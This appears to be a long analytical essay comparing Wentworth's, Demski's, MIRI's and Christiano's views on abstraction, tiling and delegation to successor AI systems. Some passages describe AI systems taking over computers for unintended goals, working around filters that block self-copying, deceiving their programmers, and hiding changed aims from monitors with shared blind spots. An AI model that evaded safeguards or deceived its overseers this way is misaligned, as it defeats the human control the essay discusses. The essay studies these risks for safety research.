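so the successor's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best available, however hard it searches. On this view Goodhart's law does its damage where the stand-in stops being even roughly right.

The guarantee depends on how tightly the errors are bounded. If errors follow a normal distribution, there is no bound, and in Demski and Garrabrant's case of errors of +10 or −10, the guarantee permits a loss of 20. Wentworth therefore needs definitions that stay close to what people mean even in strange cases, and he argues that such definitions exist. If engineers design a secure device so that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever adversary could still recover secrets from subtler statistical patterns. If they design it so that the mutual information is zero, the adversary can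 learn nothing, because mutual information captures everything that one signal reveals about another. Wentworth hopes for definitions of that quality for things like trees and human values, but nobody has one for human values.

### One decision or many

In the comments under *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, the discussion moved from maps to agents. Wentworth agreed with Demski that a theory of dynamic agency, in which a system decides repeatedly and improves, would capture most and possibly all of the agent-like behaviour that people care about, but he disagreed about how to reach that theory.

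Wentworth pictures a one-shot agent as a box drawn around one piece of a giant circuit, but he allows some freedom in where to draw it. Another commenter asked where the box would go around a person, and whether it would include the knee-jerk reflex or a habit, such as picking scabs, that no part of the person endorses. Wentworth answered that on the input side, the agent could start at the eye or at the optic nerve. On the output side, it extends to whatever it assumes it controls when it plans, so a driver might count the car as part of herself. He also imagined a theory that could treat each small feedback loop in the body as an agent of its own, since each loop takes in data and outputs a decision.

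Given that picture, he saw two ways to reach a theory of dynamic agency. Researchers could tackle it directly, or they could first understand one-shot agents and then study learning as a process that produces a series of effective one-shot agents. He predicted that nobody would get far by the direct route, but to justify his own choice of work he needed only the weaker claim that the second route was a good one. The prediction also covers other people's work, so a single solid result about learning agents that didn't rely on a theory of single decisions would count against it.

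Demski had already questioned whether one-shot agents exist outside thought experiments. Something that acts intelligently once, in isolation, might have to be a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed when particles come together by chance. Anything else that behaves like an agent probably has a learning process in its past.

Wentworth mostly agreed, and gave the example of a cat. Evolution produced cats, and fully explaining why a cat acts as it does requires studying evolution. But people knew that cats pursue goals, and roughly what those goals are and what a cat can learn, long before anyone had heard of evolution. So it is possible, and probably easier, to understand an agent without understanding what made it. Wentworth added that a theory about improvement over long periods fits cats poorly, because they learn a little but don't live forever or converge on ideal behaviour. He still wanted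 to be able to talk about them as agents.

Demski thought the example overstated the case, since cats also learn and don't get everything right on the first try. He also cited Wentworth's own work. In person, Wentworth had compared a single-celled organism's decision-making to gradient descent rather than to an agent that calculates the best action and takes it. Gradient descent takes many small steps, each in whatever direction improves things at the moment. To Demski this looked more dynamic than static, though he called it a fuzzy area. If even a single cell looks like a learner, it is hard to find a natural agent simple enough to be one-shot.

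Wentworth has kept returning to such organisms. In *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021), he listed whether *E. coli* is an agent, and whether it has a model of the world or anything like a goal, among the questions that nobody yet knew how to approach. He discussed the bacterium again in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk.

The cat example supports less than Wentworth wanted it to. It shows that people can recognise an agent's goals without knowing where the agent came from, so a theorist of single decisions would have something to study. But people managed this without any theory of one-shot agency, so the example doesn't establish which theory should come first.

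Wentworth's argument from training is better. Evolution is an optimising process that produced cats, and training an AI system is another that may produce a system with goals of its own, which researchers call a mesa-optimiser. Wentworth expected these products to be finite and more like one-shot agents than the processes that produce them are. People who worry about AI mostly worry about the product, and care about training because of what it produces. A theory of learning would therefore need some account of one-shot agents just to define its subject. Knowing what an effective one-shot agent looks like would also make it much easier to ask which processes produce one.

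Demski replied that this treated the two pictures as rivals, when a theory of learning can still describe what the learner is like at a given moment. He also admitted that he had sometimes put them in the opposite order, with learning over unlimited time as the easy problem and one-shot rationality as the hard one to leave for later. Theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems, which is a weakness and close to Wentworth's complaint about cats.

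Demski called single decisions hard because the tidy static theories assume an agent with unlimited computing power that knows everything that follows from what it knows. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that let agents model one another without paradox, are an example. A realistic theory would have to define what it means for an agent to make a single decision well when it hasn't had time to work out the consequences of its own beliefs. According to Demski, this had proved quite challenging. The success he cited was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves over time but can be wrong at any particular moment.

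So whether Wentworth's starting point is easy depends on which one-shot agent he means. An idealised agent is easier to study but lacks the limits on thinking that make delegation difficult. Demski's remarks suggest that a realistic agent, which has those limits, may be no easier to study than one that learns. Wentworth's best answer is that a theory of abstraction is meant for agents smaller than their world, so it includes limits from the start. But those limits are on what an agent's model of the world can hold, and they don't obviously cover an agent that has a good model and hasn't finished thinking about it.

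### The bottleneck argument

Since 2021 Wentworth has written a post about his alignment plan around the end of each year, and in these posts he defends the priority of abstraction in a different way. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the general idea. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not follow a list of known steps, as someone who wants to become a doctor can, because nobody had built such an amplifier and the existing theories didn't work. Any one plan would probably have failed for reasons its author couldn't foresee.

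Wentworth would have looked for problems that blocked many different plans. He would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, including from unusual materials, and found ways to see the electric fields and currents inside them. That work would have been useful for almost any plan. It might also have led him to the importance of very pure silicon, which turned out to be one of the key discoveries. He hopes that a problem shared by all the plans people have thought of will also affect the one they haven't thought of.

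Wentworth thinks abstraction is that kind of obstacle in alignment. Interpretability researchers, for instance, try to read an AI system's concepts from its internal workings, so they have to decide which internal parts to treat as concepts. They often find that a part they chose, such as a single neuron, stands for several unrelated things. In his view, this happens because they guessed at the units, when the right ones depend on the system and on the world it learned from. With a theory of abstraction, they would know where to look. People who work on embedded agency run into the same obstacle when they ask how a concept on a map refers to something in the territory.

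Wentworth offers two pieces of evidence that the obstacle is general. The first is that Christiano and Garrabrant, who had started from other research programmes, had reached much the same problem by early 2022. This is hard for an outsider to check. When a reader of *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant probably hadn't published much on it yet.

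The second is that his research hardly changed when his plan did. In 2021 he meant to build an AI system that would learn human values. A year later he thought it was probably better to aim for corrigibility, which roughly means a system that accepts correction from the people in charge of it. Either way, he would need to find the relevant concept inside the system, so he carried on with abstraction. This is fairly weak evidence that abstraction is a bottleneck for both plans, because a researcher who simply liked the subject and kept finding uses for it would also have carried on.

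Demski could apply the same test to robust delegation. In the successful outcome Wentworth considered typical in 2023, people understand an AI system's internal concepts well enough to find a good goal among them, then write that goal into the part of the system that searches for plans. They are then delegating to an agent that may be more capable than they are. If the plan has the system improve itself, it also depends on whether the goal survives. By Wentworth's own standard, then, delegation looks like a bottleneck too. He needs to show that people can make progress on abstraction first, and he argues for this by comparison with engineering. Someone in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower, he suggests, should have studied materials and the strength of beams before trying to build ever taller towers. That is good advice for towers because builders knew that towers depend on beams, but it is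 disputed whether delegation depends on abstraction in the same way.

### Self-modification in the "Plan" posts

In *The Plan*, Wentworth uses tiling as an example of how MIRI went wrong. He thought its researchers had mostly asked how to build an AI system with certain guarantees, when they should have been trying to understand agents in general. As a result, they set up the tiling problem as one in which proof systems prove things about successor proof systems. He would have treated an agent that copies itself as "a baseline model for evolution". A theorist could start with a model of exact copying, add small errors as mutations, and compare the result with how living things evolve. He expected this more general theory to be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning all supply data about agents.

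Changing the setting also changes the problem. MIRI's tiling agents choose what to keep in their successors, whereas the bacterium that is Wentworth's main example in *The Plan − 2023 Version* copies itself without choosing anything. He wants a mathematical test that someone could run on a physics simulation to find anything in it that reliably copies itself, even imperfectly. He guesses that about 80 per cent of that problem is defining what makes one thing a copy of another. This is plainly a question about abstraction. But a bacterium doesn't have to decide whether to trust its offspring, and its offspring are no cleverer than it is, so even a complete theory of this kind of copying would not remove the Löbian obstacle. It would help more with judging whether a changed successor still has the same goal, since that requires a standard of sameness.

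In the same post he puts "embedded tiling agents" on a list of things to do later, after what he calls a grand theorem. The theorem would show that certain structures inside a trained or evolved system tend to line up with natural divisions in the world around it. Corrigibility, which concerns how a successor should treat its makers, is also on the later list, but he thinks other people could probably work now on what sort of goal would make a system accept correction, without waiting for the theory of abstraction.

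*The Plan* touches on delegation again in its list of basic confusions. Wentworth asks what "trying to help" even means, and how anyone could tell whether one agent is trying to help another when the two may have completely different models of the world. This is close to Demski and Garrabrant's puzzle about helping a toddler, but Wentworth asks it about agents in general and doesn't mention one agent building the other.

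A reader of *The Plan − 2022 Update* raised a point closer to the usual form of the problem. If corrigibility is a natural concept, AI systems in general should use it when they build "child agents". The reader suspected that they might instead give their own values directly to the child agents, and so would lack the examples that would make corrigibility a natural concept for them.

Wentworth's two most recent posts barely mention the subject. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) mentions self-improvement only as something AI systems might soon do unaided, which affects how long researchers have, and delegation only as the possibility of giving alignment research to AI. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) doesn't mention tiling or self-modification. Wentworth was still working on level one six years after he proposed the order. He describes natural latents, the mathematics he and his colleague David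 Lorell had developed, as a first foothold on abstraction, and says they are looking for the next one.

One commenter on the 2025 post raised a difficulty that doesn't belong clearly to either level. People's values will change as they learn and reflect, in ways that probably depend on how human minds work. An AI system with a different kind of mind could therefore have an accurate copy of people's current values and still extend it in ways they would reject. If that is right, anyone who wants to point a successor at human values has to say how those values should change when the map improves, a question Wentworth had left for level two.

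## The case for studying delegation now

In comments from 2019, Demski argued that a theory of agents should treat them as learners, and that delegation is central enough to work on now. Most of his reasons are about learning, and these support work on delegation only indirectly, because someone could study learning for years without asking how an agent can trust its successor.

### How the agent got there

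Decision theorists usually start with an agent facing a problem and ask what it should do. Demski objected that they don't ask how the agent came to face the problem, which sometimes matters. His example was the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in which a genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer.

Suppose that 500 people out of 1,000 have the lesion, and that 400 of them smoke, compared with 100 of the other 500. Whether or not they smoke, 90 per cent of people with the lesion get cancer, and 10 per cent of those without it do. So 74 per cent of smokers get cancer, but only 26 per cent of non-smokers do. The puzzle is whether someone who enjoys smoking, and doesn't know whether she has the lesion, should smoke.

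Followers of causal decision theory consider only what an action would cause. Smoking can't cause the lesion, so they smoke. Followers of evidential decision theory judge an action by what they would expect on learning that they had taken it. They would expect a 74 per cent chance of cancer if they smoked and 26 per cent if they didn't, so they abstain and lose a pleasure without becoming any healthier. On LessWrong, the puzzle became a popular argument for causal decision theory.

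In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski called the puzzle ill-posed. If the people in it reason evidentially, they don't smoke, so there can't be 400 smokers with the lesion. He made the matching point about causal reasoners in *Coherent Care* (2026). Causal reasoners all smoke, so one who knows how she reasons must either disbelieve the statistics or conclude that they don't apply to her. Either way, her smoking would be no evidence about her genes.

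One could reply that if the lesion works by giving people an urge to smoke, a person who notices the urge already has evidence of having the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to that evidence. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of evidential decision theory. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the defence works for a related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, given an adequate account of how rational agents deliberate. This independently supports Demski, since the process leading up to the choice settles the case. But the support is limited. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extended Huttegger's framework to unstable problems, in which leaning towards one option makes another look better. She found that the framework gives no firm answer to these problems under a plausible account of the urge.

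The philosopher David Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, accepted that such problems can't arise for a fully rational agent who knows herself. But he wanted a theory that could also guide partly rational agents. Demski replies from a designer's point of view that nobody builds flaws into an agent on purpose, and that it seems unfair to judge a design by cases in which the agent starts with false beliefs about itself. A predecessor is in much the same position as the designer, because it settles in advance how its successor will decide. But it also has to worry about successors that misunderstand themselves, so it still faces Lewis's problem of how to guide partly rational agents.

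Demski also built a version of the puzzle that avoids his own objection. Half the robots in a population gain 10 points from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and each destroyed robot loses 100 points. The robots act on their preferences but can't inspect them, so they don't know which type they are. All of them occasionally smoke at random.

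If the robots reason evidentially, the smoke-lovers smoke only one and a half times as often as the others. A robot that smokes then has a 60 per cent chance of being on the list, so a smoke-lover expects −60 + 10 = −50 points from smoking and −50 from abstaining. Nearly all the smoke-lovers abstain, and the hunter destroys them anyway. If they reasoned causally, they would at least get their 10 points. Asking how the agents came to be in this situation fixed a flaw in the example, but the example still favours causal reasoning.

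### Improving over time

Demski next considered agents that haven't had time to work out everything that follows from what they know. He argued that we can't expect such an agent to get a particular decision right, under almost any definition of "right", and can only ask that it generally move in the right direction. This applies to actions as well as beliefs, since an agent may understand its situation and still not have learned how to react to it.

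*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gave this idea a mathematical form. The usual theory fails on one of the paper's examples, in which no agent can both know what it will choose and choose the best option. Option A pays 0.5 for certain. Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything that follows from its own program would know which option it was about to take. If it was about to take A, B would be better because B would pay 1. If it was about to take B, A would be better because B would pay 0.

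Their alternative evaluates an agent over an endless series of choices. The agent considers many hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. In the long run, the agent must not expect more on average than it gets. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if tests have shown that following it yields less than promised.

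An auction produces such an agent. The hypotheses bid for control of each choice, and none can bid more than it has. The winner pays what it promised and collects the reward. Suppose the agent can take a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. It cannot predict these digits, which seem to be 1 half the time. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from this bet loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins the auction, so it soon runs out of money. A small allowance lets it try again occasionally. Eventually the agent nearly always takes the bet when the safe alternative pays less than 0.5 and refuses it when the alternative pays more. If it repeatedly faces options A and B, it comes to choose A almost every time.

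So a theory of learning can give sensible answers where the theory of single decisions gives none, but it is less useful for delegation. The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues describe aim only for the reward from their present choice, regardless of how it affects later choices, so what their later selves do doesn't matter to them. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and an agent may bet badly on any particular digit.

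Logical induction has a similar gap. *Logical Induction* (2016) includes among its desiderata a method that spends just enough computing effort on a question for the right decision to become clear, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that the theory still gave no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need. An agent that has to decide this week whether to trust a successor gains little from knowing that its judgement will be good eventually. Demski expected improvement over time only "if nothing kills us", and said that researchers would really like guarantees against catastrophic mistakes. Such guarantees matter for delegation because handing control to a much more capable successor may be irreversible.

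### Which stable state

Demski also complained that equilibrium analysis finds states in which nobody has a reason to change but doesn't show which of them a population will reach. The difference is visible in the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which strategies spread if they do better than average.

Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, gives an example based on a story by Rousseau. A hunter can go after hare, which is worth 3 whatever anyone else does, or stag, which is worth 4 if his partner also hunts stag and 0 if he hunts it alone. When everyone hunts hare, nobody gains by switching to stag. When everyone hunts stag, nobody gains by switching to hare. Now let hunters meet at random, and let *p* be the share who hunt stag. Hunting stag pays 4*p* on average and hunting hare pays 3, so stag hunters do better only if *p* is above 75 per cent.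 If hunters leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the share of stag hunters in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{p \cdot 4p}{4p^2 + 3(1-p)}$$

where the bottom line is the average payoff in the population. A population that starts with 80 per cent stag hunters goes to 81.0 per cent, then 82.2, and on towards 100. One that starts with 70 per cent goes to 68.5, then 66.6, and on towards zero. The range of starting points that lead to a given state is its basin of attraction. The basin for hare is three times as large as the basin for stag, although everyone would be better off hunting stag.

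Biologists have a stricter test than equilibrium, called evolutionary stability, which a population passes, roughly, if it could resist a few newcomers with a different strategy. Demski considered it a partial patch. It doesn't help here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, any state in which a hunter would do strictly worse by switching passes the test, and both states in the stag hunt meet that condition. Finding out which one a population reaches requires knowing where it started and following the process.

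Demski thought learning worked much like evolution, with better hypotheses coming to dominate as better strategies do. An agent that keeps modifying itself might also have several stable end points. But that possibility counts against some of the work he wants people to do. A proof that a property tiles shows that agents with the property would keep it, just as a population of stag hunters keeps hunting stag. It doesn't show that training, or self-modification by an agent that started without the property, would ever produce it.

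A theory of learning may also not determine how agents end up behaving. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents, playing against each other, can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, these patterns include full cooperation and many that are worse for both players.

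Demski also suggested that agents probably don't arise without a learning process somewhere behind them. This extended Garrabrant's view that a look-up table is quite unlikely to behave like an agent unless a real agent helped produce it. If Demski is right, a theory of one-shot agents omits something that all real agents have in common. Researchers wouldn't necessarily have to study the origins of agents first, which was the point of Wentworth's cat example. Not every such origin involves delegation either, since evolution produced cats without having any goals to entrust to them.

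### Existential risk as a failed handover

Demski's most direct reason for singling out delegation was existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He described this risk as a failure of robust delegation more than a failure of decision theory or world-modelling.

A company might build a system to run its research, only for the system to take over the company's computers, and then much else, in pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. The mistake would be to hand power to a successor that didn't serve the company's goals. The system might model the world very accurately and make very good choices given its own goal. Better modelling or better decision theory would only make it more effective at pursuing that goal.

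Demski added that subsystem alignment had a similarly strong claim. The same disaster can be an example of both problems. A system that comes out of training with its own goals is a bad successor for the company. It is also a failure of subsystem alignment if the company, the training process and the product are counted as a single agent, because one part of that agent is working against the rest. Demski and Garrabrant regarded their four problems as aspects of one, so this overlap is expected, but it makes it harder to argue that delegation in particular should come first.

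The claim has a larger weakness as an argument about timing, because we can't tell from the name of a failure what knowledge would have prevented it. A bridge collapse is a failure of engineering, but the engineers may have lacked knowledge of metals. Wentworth could agree that the company's disaster was a failure of delegation and add that it happened because nobody knew how to translate a human goal into the system's concepts. That would be a reason for researchers to return to studying abstraction. The claim also doesn't cover some disasters, such as an attack that a perfectly obedient system carries out on its owner's orders. Still, understanding delegation is much of the reason people worried about AI want a theory of agents, so the theory would be incomplete without it.

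### Updateless decision theory and later selves

Demski also argued that some of the best ideas in the subject were already about continuity over time. His main example was updateless decision theory (UDT), which he valued largely because it gives an agent's later selves no reason to depart from what its earlier self wanted.

*Coherent Care* discusses a puzzle that illustrates this, called Transparent Newcomb. A very reliable predictor shows the agent two transparent boxes. The small one always contains money. The predictor fills the large one only if it expects that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one behind. An agent that sees both boxes full and reasons causally or evidentially takes both, since the money is already there. But before the prediction, the same agent would have preferred to be one that leaves the small box, because such agents find the large one full.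 It would have rewritten itself then if it could, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. An updateless agent chooses the whole policy that looks best from before the prediction, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski defends the puzzle because the predictor can work out what any agent would do and fill the large box accordingly. This includes an agent that would take both boxes and so never sees the large one full, which may seem to be the same flaw as in the smoking lesion. Nobody can set up the smoking lesion for every agent in this way, because its statistics are false for some of them.

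*Coherent Care* connects UDT with what an agent is. On this account, observers recognise an agent by its many parts and decisions that serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide and a heart pumps blood. Good advice to such an agent shouldn't set its decisions against one another. If this is right, an agent whose earlier and later selves work against each other is hardly a single agent, which supports Garrabrant's view that delegation is part of being an agent.

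UDT is only a partial answer to tiling. In 2019 Demski wrote that UDT and a related proposal, timeless decision theory, fail largely because they are static. In 2026 he described another problem. An updateless agent compares policies using a prior, its set of starting beliefs, and it is unclear what a real agent's prior should contain, including which mathematical truths it should include. He thinks this problem is serious when the human and the AI system divide up the world into different concepts. People who hand their goals to a machine will probably face this mismatch, and Wentworth expects a theory of abstraction to help with it.

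### The argument from neglect

In 2019 Demski expected the remaining easy discoveries to concern learning, because the static picture is easier to analyse and people had already discussed it much more. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for people to join his project, he wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling in the past and still did.

A neglected subject may be full of easy discoveries, or people may have left it because they couldn't find any. Demski thought people had neglected this one partly for lack of time, since they expected powerful AI soon and tiling results were still very theoretical. One commenter on his post was more excited about systems that improve while part of their learning algorithm stays fixed, partly because researchers seemed to have done more work on the theory of full self-improvement.

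The argument also has to be about something narrower than learning in general, which is already widely studied. For example, a large literature on multi-armed bandits studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which options give the best rewards. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this literature assumes there is a definite answer to what the agent would have received from the options it didn't take. Their own theory doesn't make that assumption, so it can handle surroundings that contain predictions of the agent. Learning by agents in such surroundings is the neglected subject, and their theory is some evidence that there were still discoveries to make about it.

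### What the concessions do to "hard mode"

Demski concedes that delegation might wait while people study learning, and that a single decision by a limited agent may be harder than learning over unlimited time. This makes it difficult to treat "hard mode" as the top of a single scale of difficulty. More time can make a problem easier, because early mistakes stop mattering, and even one decision gets harder when the agent is limited in how much it can think.

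A permanent handover to a more capable successor is difficult because the agent has to decide once, with limited thinking, about something it cannot foresee. Long experience won't help if the first serious mistake is final. Delegation is therefore partly a one-shot problem of the kind Wentworth wanted to study first, provided that his one-shot agents have realistic limits on their thinking.

The concessions also weaken Demski's case. If delegation can wait while people study learning, then the smoking lesion, the limits on reasoning and the stag hunt are reasons to study learning, but not to study delegation now. For that, he needs an argument about delegation itself, such as his claim about existential risk or the case he made later.

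### The case in 2024

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski gave four motivations for seeking tiling results:

- An AI system that can change itself or build other systems might discard the properties that keep people safe. Designers need to know under what conditions it would want to preserve them.
- People need to know when they can justifiably trust an AI system, which Demski treats as the AI safety problem itself.
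- With the roles reversed, the same theory could model corrigibility, by asking whether an AI system would choose to interfere with human decisions.
- Tiling is a severe test for theories of rational choice. Most existing decision theories fail it, so it could help researchers understand rationality and make better decisions themselves, including decisions about AI.

He thought that safeguards should be self-preserving even if nobody plans to let the system modify itself. People are already "in a fight with" any system that would drop its constraints as soon as it could, because they have to make sure it never gets the chance. Suppose engineers install a filter that stops a system from copying itself to other computers, and the filter obstructs something the system is trying to do. As the system becomes more capable, it gets better at finding a way around the filter, and it needs only one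 gap that the engineers missed. If the system would choose to keep the filter, its growing abilities would help protect the filter.

This is a better argument for starting now than the 2019 considerations, because it applies to any capable system with safeguards it might try to remove. It doesn't show that tiling is enough for safety. A harmful goal can tile as well as a good one, and a system that preserves its constraints might also preserve a mistake in them. Engineers might also try to keep safeguards in place despite a system's resistance, at least while the system is weak enough to contain.

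The commenter who preferred a partly fixed learning algorithm suggested it might be easier to show that such a system would end up with desirable properties. Demski replied that when designers don't know what algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. That is a good answer for trained systems, but it relies on subsystem alignment as much as on delegation.

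Demski expected it to be a long time before tiling results offered practical advice that wasn't already obvious. He could imagine researchers fully solving tiling for agents with logical uncertainty without learning much about when people can trust AI, since that work mainly covers systems whose values someone has already specified. He had also lost interest in the Löbian approach, and preferred probabilistic results about a whole system to proofs that each action is safe. Wentworth's complaint about proof systems that prove things about their successors therefore doesn't apply to the research Demski was now proposing.

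His more recent plans combine learning and delegation. In his 2026 project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, then asks when one should trust the other, according to the programme's page *Abram Demski*. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), he hopes that a better understanding of concepts and abstraction will soon let researchers define agency and corrigibility in a way that still works when an agent changes how it describes the world. His hope is based mostly on a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, who had also proved an earlier tiling result. Like Wentworth in 2019, Demski now expects abstraction to help with delegation, but he is working on both at once.

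## The case for leaving the problem to capable AI, or avoiding it

Wentworth and Demski both expected human researchers to work out a theory of delegation eventually. Paul Christiano doubted they needed to, because an AI system that reasoned as well as a person could do it for them. He was answering MIRI, which had made self-modification a main part of its research between 2013 and 2015 and had argued against leaving it to machines.

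### What MIRI would not hand to machines

MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) suggests that people might never design a superintelligent system directly. They seem likelier to build a generally intelligent system that then improves itself or builds something smarter. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about its successors. Engineers can already verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war would be much harder, because a general has to devise strategies nobody expected.

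Soares and Fallenstein expected AI systems to take over much of computer science, so they chose topics that people could make progress on now, that few others were studying, that would help with safety in particular, and that would be unsafe to hand to a machine. They left out program verification, though it was important, because many people already studied it. Computer vision could be left to AI, because a capable automated engineer could improve computer vision systems even if its own vision was poor, and almost any goal would give it a reason to try.

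Designing a system that lets people correct its mistakes is harder to leave to AI. If an AI gains by deceiving its programmers, they can't trust its work on any problem, including how to build an AI without that incentive.

Their other reason, which applies even to an honest AI, is that someone who hands over a task needs to know what the task is. People who understand probability theory could ask a machine for better and better approximations to an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Without that theory, they could only ask it for good ways to revise their confidence in things, and they would struggle to judge the answer.

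Soares and Fallenstein compared this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what a practical program should approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of general intelligence, including how an agent should reason about a smarter one.

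MIRI also had a reason to hurry. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) guessed that the fastest route to general AI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. Someone who put safety first would build something very different. If so, ordinary AI research could produce powerful systems long before anyone had the theory.

Still, MIRI and Christiano were closer than the dispute suggests. Soares and Fallenstein said that early smarter-than-human systems could do the later design work if people could trust the systems' research enough. They wanted humans to understand only enough to build a minimal reliable system of that kind. The two sides disagreed about whether that understanding had to include reasoning about successors.

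### Christiano's agent

Christiano's answer is *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from his blog on AI control. It describes an agent, A, that shares our values and can estimate any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we can. A is considering a future that contains another agent, B, which might be a new design or a later version of A.

A can estimate how good a future with B would be, just as it estimates other quantities. If B has the same goal as A, B's existence will tend to be good, and A should be able to see that. A's estimate may be wrong, but not in a direction we could have predicted, because then our estimate would be better than A's. So A will give B's existence the right weight when it decides what to do. It doesn't need a principle that whatever B proves is true, just as someone who hires a manager doesn't need a proof that all the manager's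 decisions will be correct.

Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, because a system that couldn't make such judgements wouldn't reason at a human level. If they didn't, they could probably hand it safely to a human-level AI.

The argument's weak point is that A is only as good as we are at judging much smarter minds, and people have no practice at that. Soares and Fallenstein partly anticipated the argument, granting that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. But because human reasoning is fallible and this step matters a great deal, they thought it prudent to check the agent's methods for reasoning about successors specifically.

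An unbiased estimate can also be of little use. Suppose A's unbiased estimate is that B is as likely to ruin everything as to improve it. A will then refuse to build B. A theory of delegation might have allowed A to recognise a good design and build it.

Christiano considered three arguments for working on the problem early anyway.

### The need for very high confidence

Anyone who expects a long series of ever more powerful AI systems may want near-certainty about each step. One fear is that an AI will be careless when it designs its successor. Christiano didn't take this very seriously, because an AI with well-calibrated beliefs and our values would be as careful as we would want.

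The other fear is that the AI will be careful, and therefore slow. It may have to reject most improvements, while rivals who let their systems' values drift progress faster. Research done in advance could save the careful side some time. Christiano replied that a human-level AI would be as good as people at assessing reliability, so it could do this research when the need arose. He accepted that starting early might help a little, but nobody had convinced him that it would help much.

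The more steps there are, the more confidence each one needs. Some defenders of formal proof had imagined a mind that modifies itself a billion times. If the failures were independent, keeping its total risk of losing its goals to 1 per cent would require keeping the risk from each change to about one in a hundred billion, and nobody can reach that level of confidence through ordinary judgement.

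Christiano thought that talk of billions was misleading. Until AI does most of the work of designing AI, he argued, bugs aren't catastrophic. After that, it takes only a few substantial changes to make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each give

$$1.3^{10} \approx 13.8$$

so the system ends up nearly fourteen times as capable. The number of changes that matter is then in the tens at most. This holds up well, since even a millionfold improvement takes only 53 such steps. With ten changes, a total risk of 1 per cent allows each change a risk of about one in a thousand.

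Developers could reach the same point through hundreds of small changes, but they could also save these up and release them in batches. If each batch made them 1.3 times as productive, then just before a release they would be working at 1/1.3, or 77 per cent, of the productivity they could have had, so they would never lose more than 23 per cent. If progress is proportional to the productivity of the tools in use, they would lose about an eighth on average.

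The arithmetic greatly reduces the demand for confidence but doesn't remove it. If each of 53 changes had an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting the system's goals, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one did. The count also stops when the original work becomes obsolete, but the danger may continue, because later systems will keep making changes and will judge them by whatever goals remain after the first ten.

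Christiano had several reasons for thinking that people could make each step reliable. The dangerous kind of bug would change a program's aims and give it a motive to hide the change, while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. He thought a bug that specific was probably much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions could also watch their successors at work, and might be able to monitor the calculation needed to decide when to deceive. If a change brought only a small gain, the old system could inspect the new one's arguments and output.

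He also pointed out that obscure faults are most dangerous when an attacker is looking for them, and AI design generally has no attacker. Demski and Garrabrant's adversarial form of Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt this, since a wide search through designs can itself produce an attacker. Christiano accepted that many safe designs are close to unsafe ones. He thought developers could choose designs far from any competent deceiver, but he didn't explain how they would measure that distance.

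Correlation between failures supports one of Christiano's arguments and weakens another. He argued that a change made up of many small features isn't bound to fail, partly because the failures of related changes are highly correlated. He also thought it unlikely that one unexpected situation would defeat several different monitors at once, but correlation makes this more likely. Suppose that three monitors each miss a certain fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand, but if they share a blind spot, all three miss it one time in ten. His argument therefore depends on how different the monitors are, and monitors that come from the same kind of training may not be very different.

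### Standards of reasoning

According to the second argument, whoever designs an AI determines what it will count as valid reasoning, whether or not they mean to. If they leave out a pattern of reasoning that people accept, the AI will treat it as a mistake and build successors that also reject it, so the error could be permanent. The resulting system might reason well about most things but be unable to reason about itself.

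Christiano replied that a system whose goal is accurate prediction will tend to accept whatever patterns of reasoning produce it. The system can learn the rules of arithmetic this way, much as it learns the laws of nature. People seem to have acquired logic the same way. Mathematicians have argued over the rules and changed them to fit what they found, and natural selection, which produced the human brain, doesn't use logic. People also trust their own judgement as far as experience has shown they can, rather than starting from an axiom that it is sound.

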